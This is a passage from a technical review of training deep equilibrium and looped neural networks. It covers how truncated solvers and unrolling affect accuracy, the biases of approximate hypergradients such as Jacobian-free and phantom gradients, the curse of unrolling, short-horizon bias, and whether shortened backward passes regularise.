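The best-known evidence that equilibrium models avoid the dependence on N comes from imaging. Gilton and colleagues compared two ways of training a network that, like those in the previous section, alternates a measurement-fitting step with a learned clean-up. The unrolled version ran for a fixed number of steps, 10 in the main comparison, and was trained by backpropagating through all of them. The equilibrium version ran until the relative change between steps fell below 0.001, and was trained using implicit differentiation. On deblurring, compressed sensing and MRI, the unrolled network produced good images only near 10 steps, and their quality dropped sharply beyond that. The equilibrium network gave better images over a wide range of step counts. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees*, a 2022 review of the field, repeats the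 conclusion that equilibrium networks can run past their training step count without any loss of quality.

Ramzi and colleagues object that the two networks differed in depth as well as in training method. They say the unrolled network trained with 10 plain iterations and the equilibrium network with 50 accelerated ones. The original paper puts the limits at 100 steps forward and 50 backward, so the difference may have been larger. In the scalar layer, the difference in depth alone would produce the contrast, because weights fitted through 10 steps overshoot by 54% at convergence and weights fitted through 50 steps by 0.5%, whichever gradient trained them. Ramzi and colleagues add that the equilibrium results show that quality falls when the solver takes fewer steps than in training, but not that it improves when the solver takes more.

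To separate the two explanations, Ramzi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers of equal depth, each using 18 steps of Broyden's method. They trained some by unrolling and others by implicit differentiation, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The networks trained by implicit differentiation were no more stable than the unrolled ones when M moved away from 18. The networks had to be small because unrolling stores every solver step in memory. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that holds depth constant, and its result agrees with Theorem 2.

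In *Solving Inverse Problems with Model Mismatch using Untrained Neural Networks*, Guan, Iqbal and colleagues (2024) also ran networks for more steps than they were trained with. They trained an unrolled network with five steps on deblurring, seismic data and the removal of fog from photographs. Its error stayed high until the fifth step, dropped there, and rose again with further steps. Their equilibrium network was trained with up to 30 steps and remained accurate at 100. A second unrolled network, also trained with five steps, corrects its model of the measurement process for each image as it runs. Its error stayed close to its lowest value up to step 10. The design of each step therefore affects how much a network depends on running for exactly N steps.

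Training can also fail to adapt to a small number of solver steps, N. In *i-DEQ*, Clerc, Renaud and colleagues (2026) report that a standard equilibrium network for MRI became unstable when its forward solver stopped at 100 steps during training. Allowing 200 steps helped but did not fully prevent the instability. Training was stable at 100 steps when they added momentum to the solver, which brings it closer to the fixed point in the same number of steps. The unfinished solver destabilised training probably because the gradient formula assumes convergence.

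*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to work with few solver steps. A trained DEQ serves as the teacher, and the network learns to jump from any intermediate state straight to the teacher's fixed point. With the same few steps, it improves on the accuracy of ordinary DEQs by a factor of 2 to 20. Training can therefore prevent much of the harm from stopping the solver early at test time. The method aims to reproduce the converged answer in fewer steps, so its success is not evidence that the unfinished answer is better.

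### Looped language models

Looped language models show the same adaptation more sharply, because many of them train with very few loops. (Energy-based models that train with short sampling chains show a similar pattern.) In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained small models whose six blocks each run several times before passing their state on. One version always used two passes. The others drew the number at random for each batch, either from 1 to 6 or from 2 to 4. The table gives the loss on held-out text, in nats per token, for different numbers of passes at test time.

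| Passes in training | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | M = 6 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | – |
| 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

When models were trained with two passes, each additional pass made predictions worse, by a total of 0.83 nats at six passes. The state was still settling, however. These models normalise the state before reading it, so only its direction matters, and the change in direction per pass (one minus the cosine of the angle) shrank from 0.020 at the second pass to 0.003 at the sixth. Kolokolov concludes that the state converges to a direction that the output layer never received in training. This real network therefore behaves like the scalar layer. Stopping the loop once the state's direction has settled would give a worse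 prediction than stopping after two passes.

The model trained with a fixed two passes has the lowest loss of the three at M = 2, by 0.008 and 0.013 nats. Training with only that step count gives a small advantage there, while training with random counts loses this advantage but keeps the loss nearly constant across step counts. Overfitting probably didn't cause any of these differences, because each model processed its training text only once.

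Training with a random number of passes also changes what the later passes do. Each pass after the first has learned gates between 0 and 1 that scale its contribution. When training sometimes stopped after one pass, the gates fell to between about 0.1 and 0.5, and later passes made only small corrections to an already usable answer. When training always used at least two passes, most gates stayed much higher, and the model was useless with a single pass (M = 1).

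When a network is trained with a random number of loops, running more loops than it saw in training does little harm but doesn't improve accuracy. *dLoop* (2026), a language model that generates text by diffusion, was trained with a random number of extra loops, from zero to three. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, peaked at 79.2% with two extra loops, and was 78.2% with three, 78.1% with four and 78.4% with five.

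Larger models with a fixed N seem to degrade more gently. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, tested the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro on a true-or-false task about logic circuits, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was highest, at 64.2%, with four loops, the number used in training, and fell to 58.3% with 32.

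They also investigated which parts of the model depend on the training conditions. In small models trained from scratch, they removed the normalisation between loops after training, which ruined the answers. Retraining only the output layer recovered a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it. The states had kept the information, but the last layers could decode it only in the form they were trained on. Models trained without this normalisation from the start coped better with unfamiliar loop counts, so the dependence on N comes partly from the architecture.

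*From Growing to Looping* (2026) notes that looped models trained with a fixed number of loops often get worse with more loops. It reports an exception in language models that gained layers gradually during training and did not loop until test time. Repeating four of their middle layers then as much as doubled their accuracy on a word-copying task, whereas an ordinary model rarely benefited from such repetition. One repetition brought most of the gain, and more than two often reduced it.

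Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, come closest to the comparison needed to test for regularisation. They trained models of 318 million parameters, each with a different fixed number of loops, and tested each at several loop counts. Every model did best at the loop count it was trained with, and the model trained with nine loops did much worse at 12. When each model ran at its training loop count, the score on 21 groups of benchmarks rose from 15.4 with three loops to 15.6 with six and 16.2 with nine, then fell to 15.7 with 12.

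A benefit from stopping early could explain that fall, but so could chance or harder optimisation. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary looped models of this size already failed to train properly at nine loops. The 12-loop model's score varied from 15.6 to 16.2 depending on the type of attention used, a range as wide as the whole fall. From nine to 12 loops, the loss on held-out text rose by only 0.002 bits per byte.

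## When do gradients from an unfinished inner loop still train a network?

Implicit differentiation gives the correct gradient only at the exact solution of the inner problem, and many networks that use it never reach that solution. The published DEQs tested by Ramzi and colleagues still trained well, but the MRI network of Clerc and colleagues became unstable when its solver stopped at 100 steps. Training can tolerate a large error in the gradient as long as the error stays smaller than the gradient and shrinks along with it.

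### Where the error comes from

The hypergradient is the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights, taken through the solution of the inner problem. For an inner equation z = f(z, θ), the chain rule gives

hypergradient = Uᵀ · (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z\*).

The vector ∇ℓ(z\*) is the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the state. J and U are the Jacobians of f with respect to the state and the weights, respectively. In the scalar layer z ← 0.9·z + θ, J is 0.9, U is 1 and the inverse (1 − J)⁻¹ is 10.

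Truncation can introduce an error in two places. First, if the solver stops after N steps, the formula uses the values of J, U and ∇ℓ at z_N instead of at z\*. Second, inverting I − J takes a lot of computation in a large network, so practitioners approximate the inverse with K steps of an iterative method.

These errors have different effects. Suppose again that the scalar layer should output 10, with the loss ½(z − 10)². The exact hypergradient is 10·(10θ − 10), which is zero at θ = 1. Using a converged state but only five terms of the series for the inverse gives 4.10·(10θ − 10). This is 59% too small but still zero at θ = 1, so training is slower but still ends at θ = 1. With an exact inverse but a state stopped after five steps, training ends at θ = 2.44, as in the earlier examples.

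That weight is wrong only if the solver will later run to convergence. For a network that always stops at five steps, unrolling computes the exact gradient of the loss, so a small enough gradient step always reduces the loss. An implicit gradient computed at an unfinished state doesn't guarantee this, because it is generally not the gradient of any loss.

### How large an error training can tolerate

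Let ∇ be the exact gradient of the training loss and g = ∇ + e the estimate, with error e. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. If the weights change by −γg, with a step size γ of at most 1/L, then

change in loss ≤ −γ∇·g + ½γ²L‖g‖² ≤ ½γ(‖e‖² − ‖∇‖²).

The loss therefore falls whenever the error is shorter than the true gradient (a relative error ‖e‖/‖∇‖ below 1), whatever direction the error points in.

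Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyse a whole training run. They assume that the squared gradient error ‖e‖² is at most m‖∇‖² + ζ², where m covers error that shrinks with the gradient and ζ² covers error that does not. If ζ is zero and m is below 1, training still reaches a stationary point, where the exact gradient is zero. It needs up to 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many when random noise from small data batches dominates. A relative error of 0.9 gives m = 0.81, which makes these factors about 5 and 28.

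If ζ is not zero, training reaches only a neighbourhood of a stationary point, in which the squared gradient is about ζ²/(1 − m). Ajalloeian and Stich show that no better bound is possible in general. For example, training the scalar layer with a stopped state stops at θ = 2.44, where an error of −144 cancels the converged loss's exact gradient of 144.

The loss can be large even when the gradient is small. Ajalloeian and Stich describe a V-shaped loss with a rounded tip, whose slope is 1 to the right of the tip. A constant error of −2 makes the computed slope −1 there, so each update moves the weight further from the minimum. The loss grows without limit while the true slope stays at 1.

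A relative error below 1 is sufficient for descent but not necessary. An estimate that points in the same direction as the true gradient but is three times as long has a relative error of 2, yet following it still reduces the loss if the step size is small enough. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) extends convergence results for unbiased gradients to a weaker condition, which requires only that the average estimate has a large enough component along the true gradient.

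### What K terms of the series compute

The standard approximation to the inverse is the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1 + a + a² + …:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …

The series converges if every eigenvalue of J is below 1 in magnitude. Multiplying the sum of its first K terms, S_K, by I − J gives I − Jᴷ, because the intermediate terms cancel. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue a, the truncated series gives a fraction 1 − aᴷ of the exact factor. This fraction shrinks the training signal, whereas the filter factors for early-stopped regression, which have the same form, shrink the solution.

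Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0. Each direction has its own weight, and ∇ℓ is 1 in both. The exact inverse multiplies the directions by 10 and 1, so the exact gradient is (10, 1). A single term multiplies both by 1, so the one-term gradient is (1, 1), which points about 39 degrees away from the exact gradient.

| Terms K | Factor, eigenvalue 0.9 | Factor, eigenvalue 0 | Angle to exact gradient | Relative error | Damped factors |
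|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 39° | 0.90 | 0.91 and 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1 | 8° | 0.59 | 3.33 and 0.83 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 1 | 0.8° | 0.12 | 6.67 and 0.95 |
| All | 10 | 1 | 0° | 0 | 10 and 1 |

Even one term (K = 1) satisfies the descent condition here, because the relative error is below 1. This is the simplest argument for training equilibrium models with Jacobian-free gradients, which use only that term.

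The argument can fail when several directions share a weight. Suppose that increasing one weight by 1 raises the input to the slow direction by 1 and lowers the input to the fast direction by 5. The exact gradient is 10 − 5 = 5, but the one-term gradient is 1 − 5 = −4, so training with it moves the weight the wrong way. The sign is correct only with seven or more terms. A contractive layer therefore does not guarantee that a one-term gradient reduces the loss, because the result also depends on how the weights enter the layer.

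One term is exact along the direction with eigenvalue 0, because the layer reaches its fixed point there in a single step. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) uses this by differentiating only the last step of a solver, which gives a small error when the solver converges fast. With Newton's method, whose Jacobian is zero at the solution, differentiating the last step is enough. Switching to a faster solver such as Broyden's method does not by itself make a DEQ's one-term gradient more accurate, because that gradient uses the Jacobian of the layer, which is the same whichever solver finds the fixed point.

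### Truncation as damping

When the inner problem is a minimisation, J is I − αH, where α is the solver's step size and H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures of the inner loss. The hypergradient then needs H⁻¹, which multiplies a direction of curvature λ by 1/λ. With K terms of the series, the factor is instead

(1 − (1 − αλ)ᴷ)/λ.

For steep directions, this is close to 1/λ. For very shallow ones it approaches αK, however small λ becomes. A damped inverse, (H + εI)⁻¹, has the factor 1/(λ + ε), which is also close to 1/λ in steep directions and approaches 1/ε in shallow ones. The two agree at both ends if

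ε = 1/(αK).

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) uses this approximation to analyse truncated hypergradients. The approximation is rough for intermediate numbers of terms, as the last column of the table (α = 1) shows. With 20 terms, the truncated series gives a factor of 8.78 for the slow direction, while the damped factor is 6.67.

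Damping gives the hypergradient of a modified inner problem that adds a penalty of ½ε times the squared distance from the original inner solution. The penalty limits how far the inner solution can move in shallow directions when the outer parameters change. Using fewer terms of the series strengthens this penalty. Vicol and colleagues add that unrolling K steps of gradient descent has the same effect on a quadratic inner loss. On other losses, unrolling matches the series exactly only if it starts at a stationary point.

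This damping of the gradient does not necessarily change the trained network. If some weights make ∇ℓ zero for every example, the truncated gradient is also zero there. The trained weights do change when the network cannot fit all its targets. Suppose the two directions share one weight θ, with fixed points 10θ and θ and targets 10 and 3. The exact gradient leads to θ = 1.02, with a training loss of 1.98. The one-term gradient leads to θ = 1.18, with a loss of 3.31, because it underweights the slow direction.

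When many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, truncation can also change which one training finds, because it distorts the gradient. This effect of damping matters most in meta-learning and other nested training problems. In both cases truncation changes what the network learns, as any regulariser must, but the derivation doesn't imply that the new solution predicts better.

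### Why "noisy gradient" is often the wrong name

With a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps, truncating the gradient introduces a systematic bias. The one-term gradient of the scalar layer, for example, is a tenth of the right size on every update, and averaging over many updates doesn't correct it. Noise in stochastic gradient descent varies from one update to the next and averages to zero, so we can't assume that the benefits people attribute to it carry over to truncated gradients.

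In Ajalloeian and Stich's bounds, a smaller step size reduces the effect of noise on the final result but not the error floor caused by constant bias.

The error varies with the starting point, the step count and the data batch, but only the variation around its average is noise. If a training run draws K as 1 or 5 with equal probability, the average factor in the scalar layer is 2.55, far below the converged value of 10. Drawing a random number of steps, as Huginn does with its loops, therefore adds noise without removing the bias relative to a converged model.

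### Removing the bias with a random stopping point

Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, remove the bias by reweighting. They write the exact gradient as a sum of corrections, where correction n is the difference between the gradients after n and n − 1 steps. Their method stops at a random step and enlarges the corrections it has computed to make up for those it omits. One version, known as Russian roulette, dates back to von Neumann and Ulam. It divides each computed correction by the probability of reaching that step, so that every correction counts in full on average.

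In the scalar layer, correction n is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. If the calculation continues after each term with probability 0.9, the probability of reaching term n is also 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing each computed term by its probability of being reached therefore gives 1, and the estimate is the number of terms computed. Its average is 10, the correct factor, but its standard deviation is 9.5. Lowering the probability of continuing to 0.8 halves the average number of terms to five but makes the variance infinite. The variance is finite only if that probability is above 0.81.

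Another version keeps only the last correction and divides it by the probability of stopping there. With the same random stopping points, it always gives 10 in the direction with eigenvalue 0.9. In the direction with eigenvalue 0, where the right factor is 1, it gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Beatson and Adams prove that if the corrections shrink fast enough, this single-sample version can keep both variance and average computation bounded, however long full convergence would take. It is enough for the corrections to shrink geometrically, or faster than n to the power −1.5.

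The experiments gave mixed results. When fitting the parameters of a predator-prey model, single-sample estimators did better than the full calculation for the same amount of computation, but some Russian roulette runs seemed to end at the same biased solution as a fixed truncation. When training a recurrent network with 5.9 million parameters to predict Wikipedia text, the randomised estimators sped up early training. They then fell back on the full calculation and progressed slightly more slowly, because they used extra computation to tune the stopping probabilities.

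### The curse of unrolling

More solver steps bring the state closer to the solution, but they can temporarily make its derivative less accurate. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling*.

The scalar layer, with its slope a as the trainable weight, shows how the error in an unrolled derivative can grow. With a = 0.9 and θ = 1, the fixed point is 10 and its derivative with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)² = 100. Unrolling updates the derivative D alongside the state z, by D ← 0.9·D + z. Each step shrinks the derivative's error by a tenth, then adds the state's error to it. If the state starts far from the fixed point, the state's error can add more than the shrinkage removes.

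| Steps | State error, start at −20 | Derivative error, start at −20 | Derivative error, start at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 159 | 52 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 93 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 21 | 2 |

When the inner loop starts from −20, seven steps halve the state error but leave the derivative less accurate than it was at the start. The derivative error does not fall below its starting value until step 19.

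Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, prove a general bound for contractive solvers. If each step shrinks the state error by at least a factor ρ, the derivative error after k steps is at most

ρᵏ·d₀ + k·ρᵏ⁻¹·Γ·e₀.

Here d₀ and e₀ are the initial errors of the derivative and the state, and Γ measures how much the solver's slopes change with the state. The factor k appears because each of the k steps contributes an error of the same size by the end, since earlier contributions start larger but have longer to shrink. The product k·ρᵏ⁻¹ rises before it falls, so this upper bound allows the derivative error to do the same but doesn't prove that it will.

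The effect is strongest for slow solvers. For gradient descent on quadratic problems, Scieur and colleagues show that the error can grow by a factor of the order of the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature), peaking after about that many steps. The state converges fastest with a step size of nearly 2 divided by the largest curvature. Under a simplifying assumption about the starting point, the derivative bound falls from the first step only if the step size is below 1.41 divided by that curvature, and this smaller step slows convergence. Scieur and colleagues also designed a solver that avoids the initial growth on quadratics, but they caution that it might not work well on other problems.

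A simpler remedy is to leave the early steps out of the derivative. If the scalar solver starts at −20 and takes 20 steps, differentiating through all of them gives a gradient error of 93, while differentiating through only the last nine gives 75. A shorter backward pass can therefore make the gradient more accurate, which is another way it can lower test error without regularising.

Mehmood and colleagues also use the saved computation for more forward steps. In their example, a solver that runs and differentiates 500 steps could instead run 800 and differentiate the last 400 with the same amount of computation. They tested this on least-squares problems with 50 equations and between 2 and 40 unknowns. The largest cut they tried, which removed 80% of the derivative steps, worked best in the slowest-converging cases, with 30 and 40 unknowns. Smaller cuts were better when the solver converged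 faster. With a deliberately small step size, the derivative error hardly grew to begin with, and truncation did not help. Their formula for the best cut depends on constants that are usually unknown for a neural network.

Warm starts have a similar effect, as the table's last column shows. Starting the solver from its previous result skips the early steps that would add most of the error. This works if the inner problem changes only slightly between updates. Warm starts can also keep truncation from changing where training ends, because successive short runs add up to one long run as the outer parameters settle. Vicol and colleagues prove that any fixed point of a warm-started method with few inner steps is also a fixed point of the same method with a converged inner solver.

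### Unrolling or implicit differentiation?

Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, compared both methods on inner problems that contract by a factor q per step. Their bound for unrolling t steps is

error ≤ (c₁ + c₂·t/q + c₃)·qᵗ,

where the constants depend on the problem. It contains the same product of t and qᵗ that causes the curse. For implicit differentiation, the error depends separately on how fast the state converges and how fast a second solver converges on the linear system that replaces the inverse. If that solver is the Neumann series, its error shrinks as qᴷ. With q = 0.9 and the constants set aside, qᵗ falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, while t·qᵗ⁻¹ needs 88.

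Grazzi and colleagues rank implicit differentiation with conjugate gradient, a faster linear solver, as the most efficient of the methods they analysed, and their experiments support this ranking. In the example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0, conjugate gradient would find the exact inverse in two steps. However, it requires a symmetric matrix, which a minimisation provides but a DEQ's layer usually doesn't.

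Both methods take similar time per step, but unrolling needs more memory, so researchers often truncate it. For example, *PERK* (2025), a method that adapts a language model to each long document it reads, saves memory by backpropagating through only some of its inner training steps.

### Short-horizon bias

Accurate gradients do not help if stopping the inner loop early makes the wrong outer parameters score best. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies methods that tune a network's learning rate by gradient descent. The inner loop is a training run, and the outer parameters are the learning rate and its schedule. A real run takes thousands of steps, so these methods usually minimise the loss after a much shorter run. As a result, they choose learning rates that are far too small.

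The bias arises because the training loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Noise from the data batches makes the weights fluctuate in the steep directions, and lowering the learning rate damps these fluctuations at once. Progress in the shallow directions needs a high learning rate for a long time and lowers the loss only a little in the short term. On a noisy quadratic problem with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead reached a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 42.19 for the best constant setting and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the full 250 steps. The bias disappeared when the gradients contained no noise, and in theory it should also disappear when all directions have the same curvature.

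Wu and colleagues then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network on MNIST, using horizons of between 100 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. Even the schedule tuned for 1,000 steps gave noticeably higher test error than those tuned for longer horizons. Short horizons raised both training loss and test error, so they caused underfitting rather than regularisation.

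Removing the noise from the short run did not solve the problem. When the short run used a single batch of data throughout, the method set the learning rates too high, and training became unstable.

How much a short horizon harms results depends on the task. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short horizons with differentiation through an entire, deliberately brief, training run. The full horizon gave substantially better results on small regression datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The paper suggests that more complex problems have many similarly good local optima, where an optimiser can get stuck whatever its horizon.

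Randomised truncation is one remedy. On an MNIST learning-rate task modelled on one by Wu and colleagues, Beatson and Adams's single-sample estimator converged faster than fixed truncations, which appeared to reach biased solutions. The full calculation ended with a slightly lower loss but took much longer. The Russian roulette estimator converged very poorly.

Work on learned optimisers, small networks that compute the weight updates for other networks, mostly uses a different remedy, persistent evolution strategies (PES). PES randomly perturbs the learned optimiser and measures how the loss changes over a short segment of the inner run. The next segment starts where the last one ended, and PES keeps a running total of the perturbations. *Celo2* (2026), which trains a learned optimiser with PES, explains that this total accounts for effects that carry over from one segment to the next. The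 gradient is then unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the full run's loss.

An unbiased gradient does not help with stages of training that the inner runs rarely reach. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods restart every inner run from random weights, so they spend most of their computation on the early steps. Their method often resumes instead from a state saved when the previous run reached its lowest loss. Resuming too often made training unstable, so the learned optimiser begins by imitating a standard one, AdamW or Muon, and gradually takes over.

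Huang and colleagues trained their optimiser on four datasets of tiny images and then used it to train language models. It reached a lower validation loss than AdamW and Muon on models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. The imitation accounts for part of the gain, and adding the saved states further improved performance on long runs.

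## Does a shortened backward pass make equilibrium and recursive models generalise better?

Deep equilibrium models trained with a shortened backward pass usually classify images about as well as models trained with exact gradients, and sometimes slightly better. However, a recursive puzzle solver lost 31 percentage points of accuracy when trained with the shortest backward pass. Some researchers suggest that the gains come from regularisation, but most of their experiments also changed other things.

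### Three cheaper gradients

Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) proposed Jacobian-free backpropagation in *JFB*. The solver first finds the fixed point without recording its steps. The layer then runs once more from that point, and ordinary backpropagation goes through only that run. This gives the one-term (K = 1) gradient from the previous section.

A small enough step along this gradient lowers the loss on a training example if two conditions hold. First, the layer must be contractive, meaning that each step multiplies distances between states by at most γ < 1. Second, the weights must be able to move the state about equally easily in every direction. If we ignore the output layer, this means that the largest eigenvalue of UUᵀ is at most 1/γ times the smallest, where U is the layer's Jacobian with respect to its weights. The earlier example, in which the one-term gradient had the wrong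 sign, fails the second condition because a single weight controlled two directions.

The condition is very strict for slow layers. With γ = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue can exceed the smallest by only 11%. Wu Fung and colleagues did not enforce the condition, and their networks trained well anyway. They suggest that the worst case rarely occurs in practice and that averaging over many examples helps. They also proved that the gradient still works if the solver stops close enough to the fixed point, but their proof doesn't give a specific distance.

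Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, keep a few steps instead of one. Starting from the solver's final state, their method takes K damped steps,

z ← (1 − β)·z + β·f(z),

and backpropagates through all of them. The damping factor β lies between 0 and 1, and common settings are K = 5 and β = 0.5. They call the result a phantom gradient. A second version uses K terms of the Neumann series for the damped layer, with every term evaluated at the solver's final state. The two versions give the same gradient if the solver has converged.

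Damping makes the gradient less accurate but limits its size. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0, damping with β = 0.5 lowers the five-term factors from 4.10 and 1 to 2.26 and 0.97. This increases the angle between the approximate and exact gradients from 8 to 17 degrees. However, as an eigenvalue approaches 1, the exact factor grows without limit, while the damped factor never exceeds βK = 2.5.

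The condition for the Neumann version to lower the loss is

‖Bᴷ‖ < 1/r,

where B is the Jacobian of the damped step and r is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of UUᵀ. With one undamped term, this is essentially Wu Fung and colleagues' condition. If the slowest direction has slope 0.9 and r is 10, the guarantee needs 22 undamped terms, or 45 with β = 0.5, so it does not cover the usual five. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. During a real training run on CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues found that the phantom gradient kept pointing in broadly the same direction as the exact one, though the agreement weakened slightly as training went on.

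The third method reuses an estimate of the inverse Jacobian from the forward pass. Broyden's method builds this estimate while searching for the fixed point. Nguyen and Mauch (2022), in *Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models*, use it to compute the gradient, so the backward pass doesn't need its own solver. They offer no convergence guarantee, and they warn that the estimate may be badly biased if the forward solver has not converged.

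### Accuracy and speed against exact gradients

In the table, "exact" means implicit differentiation with an iterative solver in the backward pass. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Exact gradient | Cheaper gradient | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Fung and colleagues, SVHN (house numbers), one step | 90.1% | 94.1% | 2.5× |
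| Same, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 93.7% | 3.6× |
| Geng and colleagues, CIFAR-10, five steps | 93.8% | 95.0% | 1.4× |
| Same, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.7% | 1.7× |
| Same, WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 | 25.7 | 1.7× |
| Nguyen and Mauch, CIFAR-10, one step | 91.6% | 91.6% | 2.0× |
| Same, five series terms | 91.6% | 93.4% | 1.7× |
| Same, reused inverse | 91.6% | 92.0% | 2.2× |

Wu Fung and colleagues reported the largest gains, but these provide little evidence about regularisation. Their one-step networks used batch normalisation, which usually makes training easier, while their exact-gradient networks did not because the backward solver failed to converge with it. They also kept the settings they had chosen for their own method. When they used more terms of the Neumann series on MNIST, test accuracy stayed about the same and training slowed down.

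Geng and colleagues' gain of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points. Easier optimisation could explain part of the gain. Early in training, the solver often can't find an accurate fixed point, so exact training normally starts by unrolling the model as an ordinary recurrent network. Without that phase, a small model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3% and varied more between runs. The unrolled phantom gradient doesn't need this phase, because backpropagating through a few real steps works whether or not the solver has converged.

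One result from the same small model does look like regularisation. With exact gradients, adding dropout, an explicit regulariser that randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised accuracy from 83.7% to 85.0%. With phantom gradients, accuracy was 85.8% without dropout and 86.1% with it. The phantom gradient's advantage was about twice as large without dropout, as the linear theory predicts for a method that regularises. However, the runs also differed in optimiser, initial unrolled phase and K, and the phantom results varied by about half a point.

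Geng and colleagues also varied the damping on PPI, a dataset of protein interactions, with K fixed at five. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 96.2% without damping, 97.4% with β = 0.8 and 98.2% with β = 0.5, compared with 97.6% for exact gradients. Stronger damping makes the gradient less exact, so this trend fits the idea that less exact gradients can generalise better. On two smaller graph datasets, the differences were well within the variation between runs.

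Nguyen and Mauch also mention that inexact gradients might help training, citing earlier work in which noisy gradients improved it, but they did not test this. If inexactness itself helped, the one-step gradient should gain the most, but it scored slightly below the exact gradient both with and without an initial unrolled phase. The five-term series scored highest without that phase, at 93.4%, and the reused inverse scored highest with it, at 93.1%. The gaps are small enough that chance may account for much of the ranking.

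### Do phantom gradients keep the Jacobian small?

Geng and colleagues make a more specific regularisation argument, based on the Jacobian's spectral radius, which governs convergence as the slope does in the scalar layer. In models trained with unrolled phantom gradients, the damped layer's spectral radius stayed at around 1. They call this implicit Jacobian regularisation, but they only observed it in training runs and leave the explanation to future work.

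A shorter backward pass could produce such an effect by reducing how strongly training pushes slow directions to become slower. If a direction has slope a and a constant input of 1, its fixed point is 1/(1 − a). The exact derivative of the fixed point with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)², while the one-step derivative is 1/(1 − a). Exact gradients therefore favour slow directions, where a is close to 1, more strongly than one-step gradients do.

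The effect on the trained weights can be small, though. Suppose there are two such directions, with starting slopes of 0.1 and 0, and training adjusts the slopes until the fixed points add up to 12. With small updates, exact gradients lead to slopes of 0.904 and 0.352, and one-step gradients to 0.898 and 0.552. The one-step gradient brings the two slopes closer together, but the largest slope, which determines how fast the solver converges, is nearly the same with either gradient.

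Truncation also can't explain why the two versions of the phantom gradient behaved differently. The Neumann version cuts off the same number of terms, yet in those runs the spectral radius surged, the gradients exploded, and accuracy fell when K was large. The unrolled version is the exact gradient of a short computation that the network performs. If those few steps drive the state away from a good answer, the loss rises and the gradient corrects the weights. The stability therefore probably comes from the match between the forward and backward computations, not from the short backward pass alone.

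Penalising the Jacobian directly is another way to test the argument. Bai and colleagues added an estimate of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries to the training loss. They computed the estimate from random vectors, without forming the full matrix, and applied the penalty to only a fraction of the training batches. The table compares their models with and without the penalty, with the number of solver steps in brackets.

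| Task | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early at test | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% (17) | 89.1% (6) | 93.1% (6) |
| ImageNet, small model | 75.4% (27) | – | 74.5% (14) |
| ImageNet, large model | 77.5% (30) | – | 76.8% (15) |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 (30) | 29.2 (12) | 24.9 (12) |

The penalty cut the number of steps by roughly half or more and made the solver much more stable. It also let the language model train with a different placement of its normalisation layers, which made training diverge without the penalty. But performance was slightly worse in every row. If phantom gradients improved accuracy by keeping the Jacobian small, an explicit penalty should be able to do the same.

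A badly tuned penalty could hide such a benefit. Bai and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on CIFAR-10 and got between 92.7% and 93.1% accuracy at six steps, compared with 93.6% without the penalty. Their penalty also acts on the whole Jacobian rather than just its largest eigenvalue, which may restrict the network more than necessary. The penalty slowed the Jacobian's growth during training but did not stop it.

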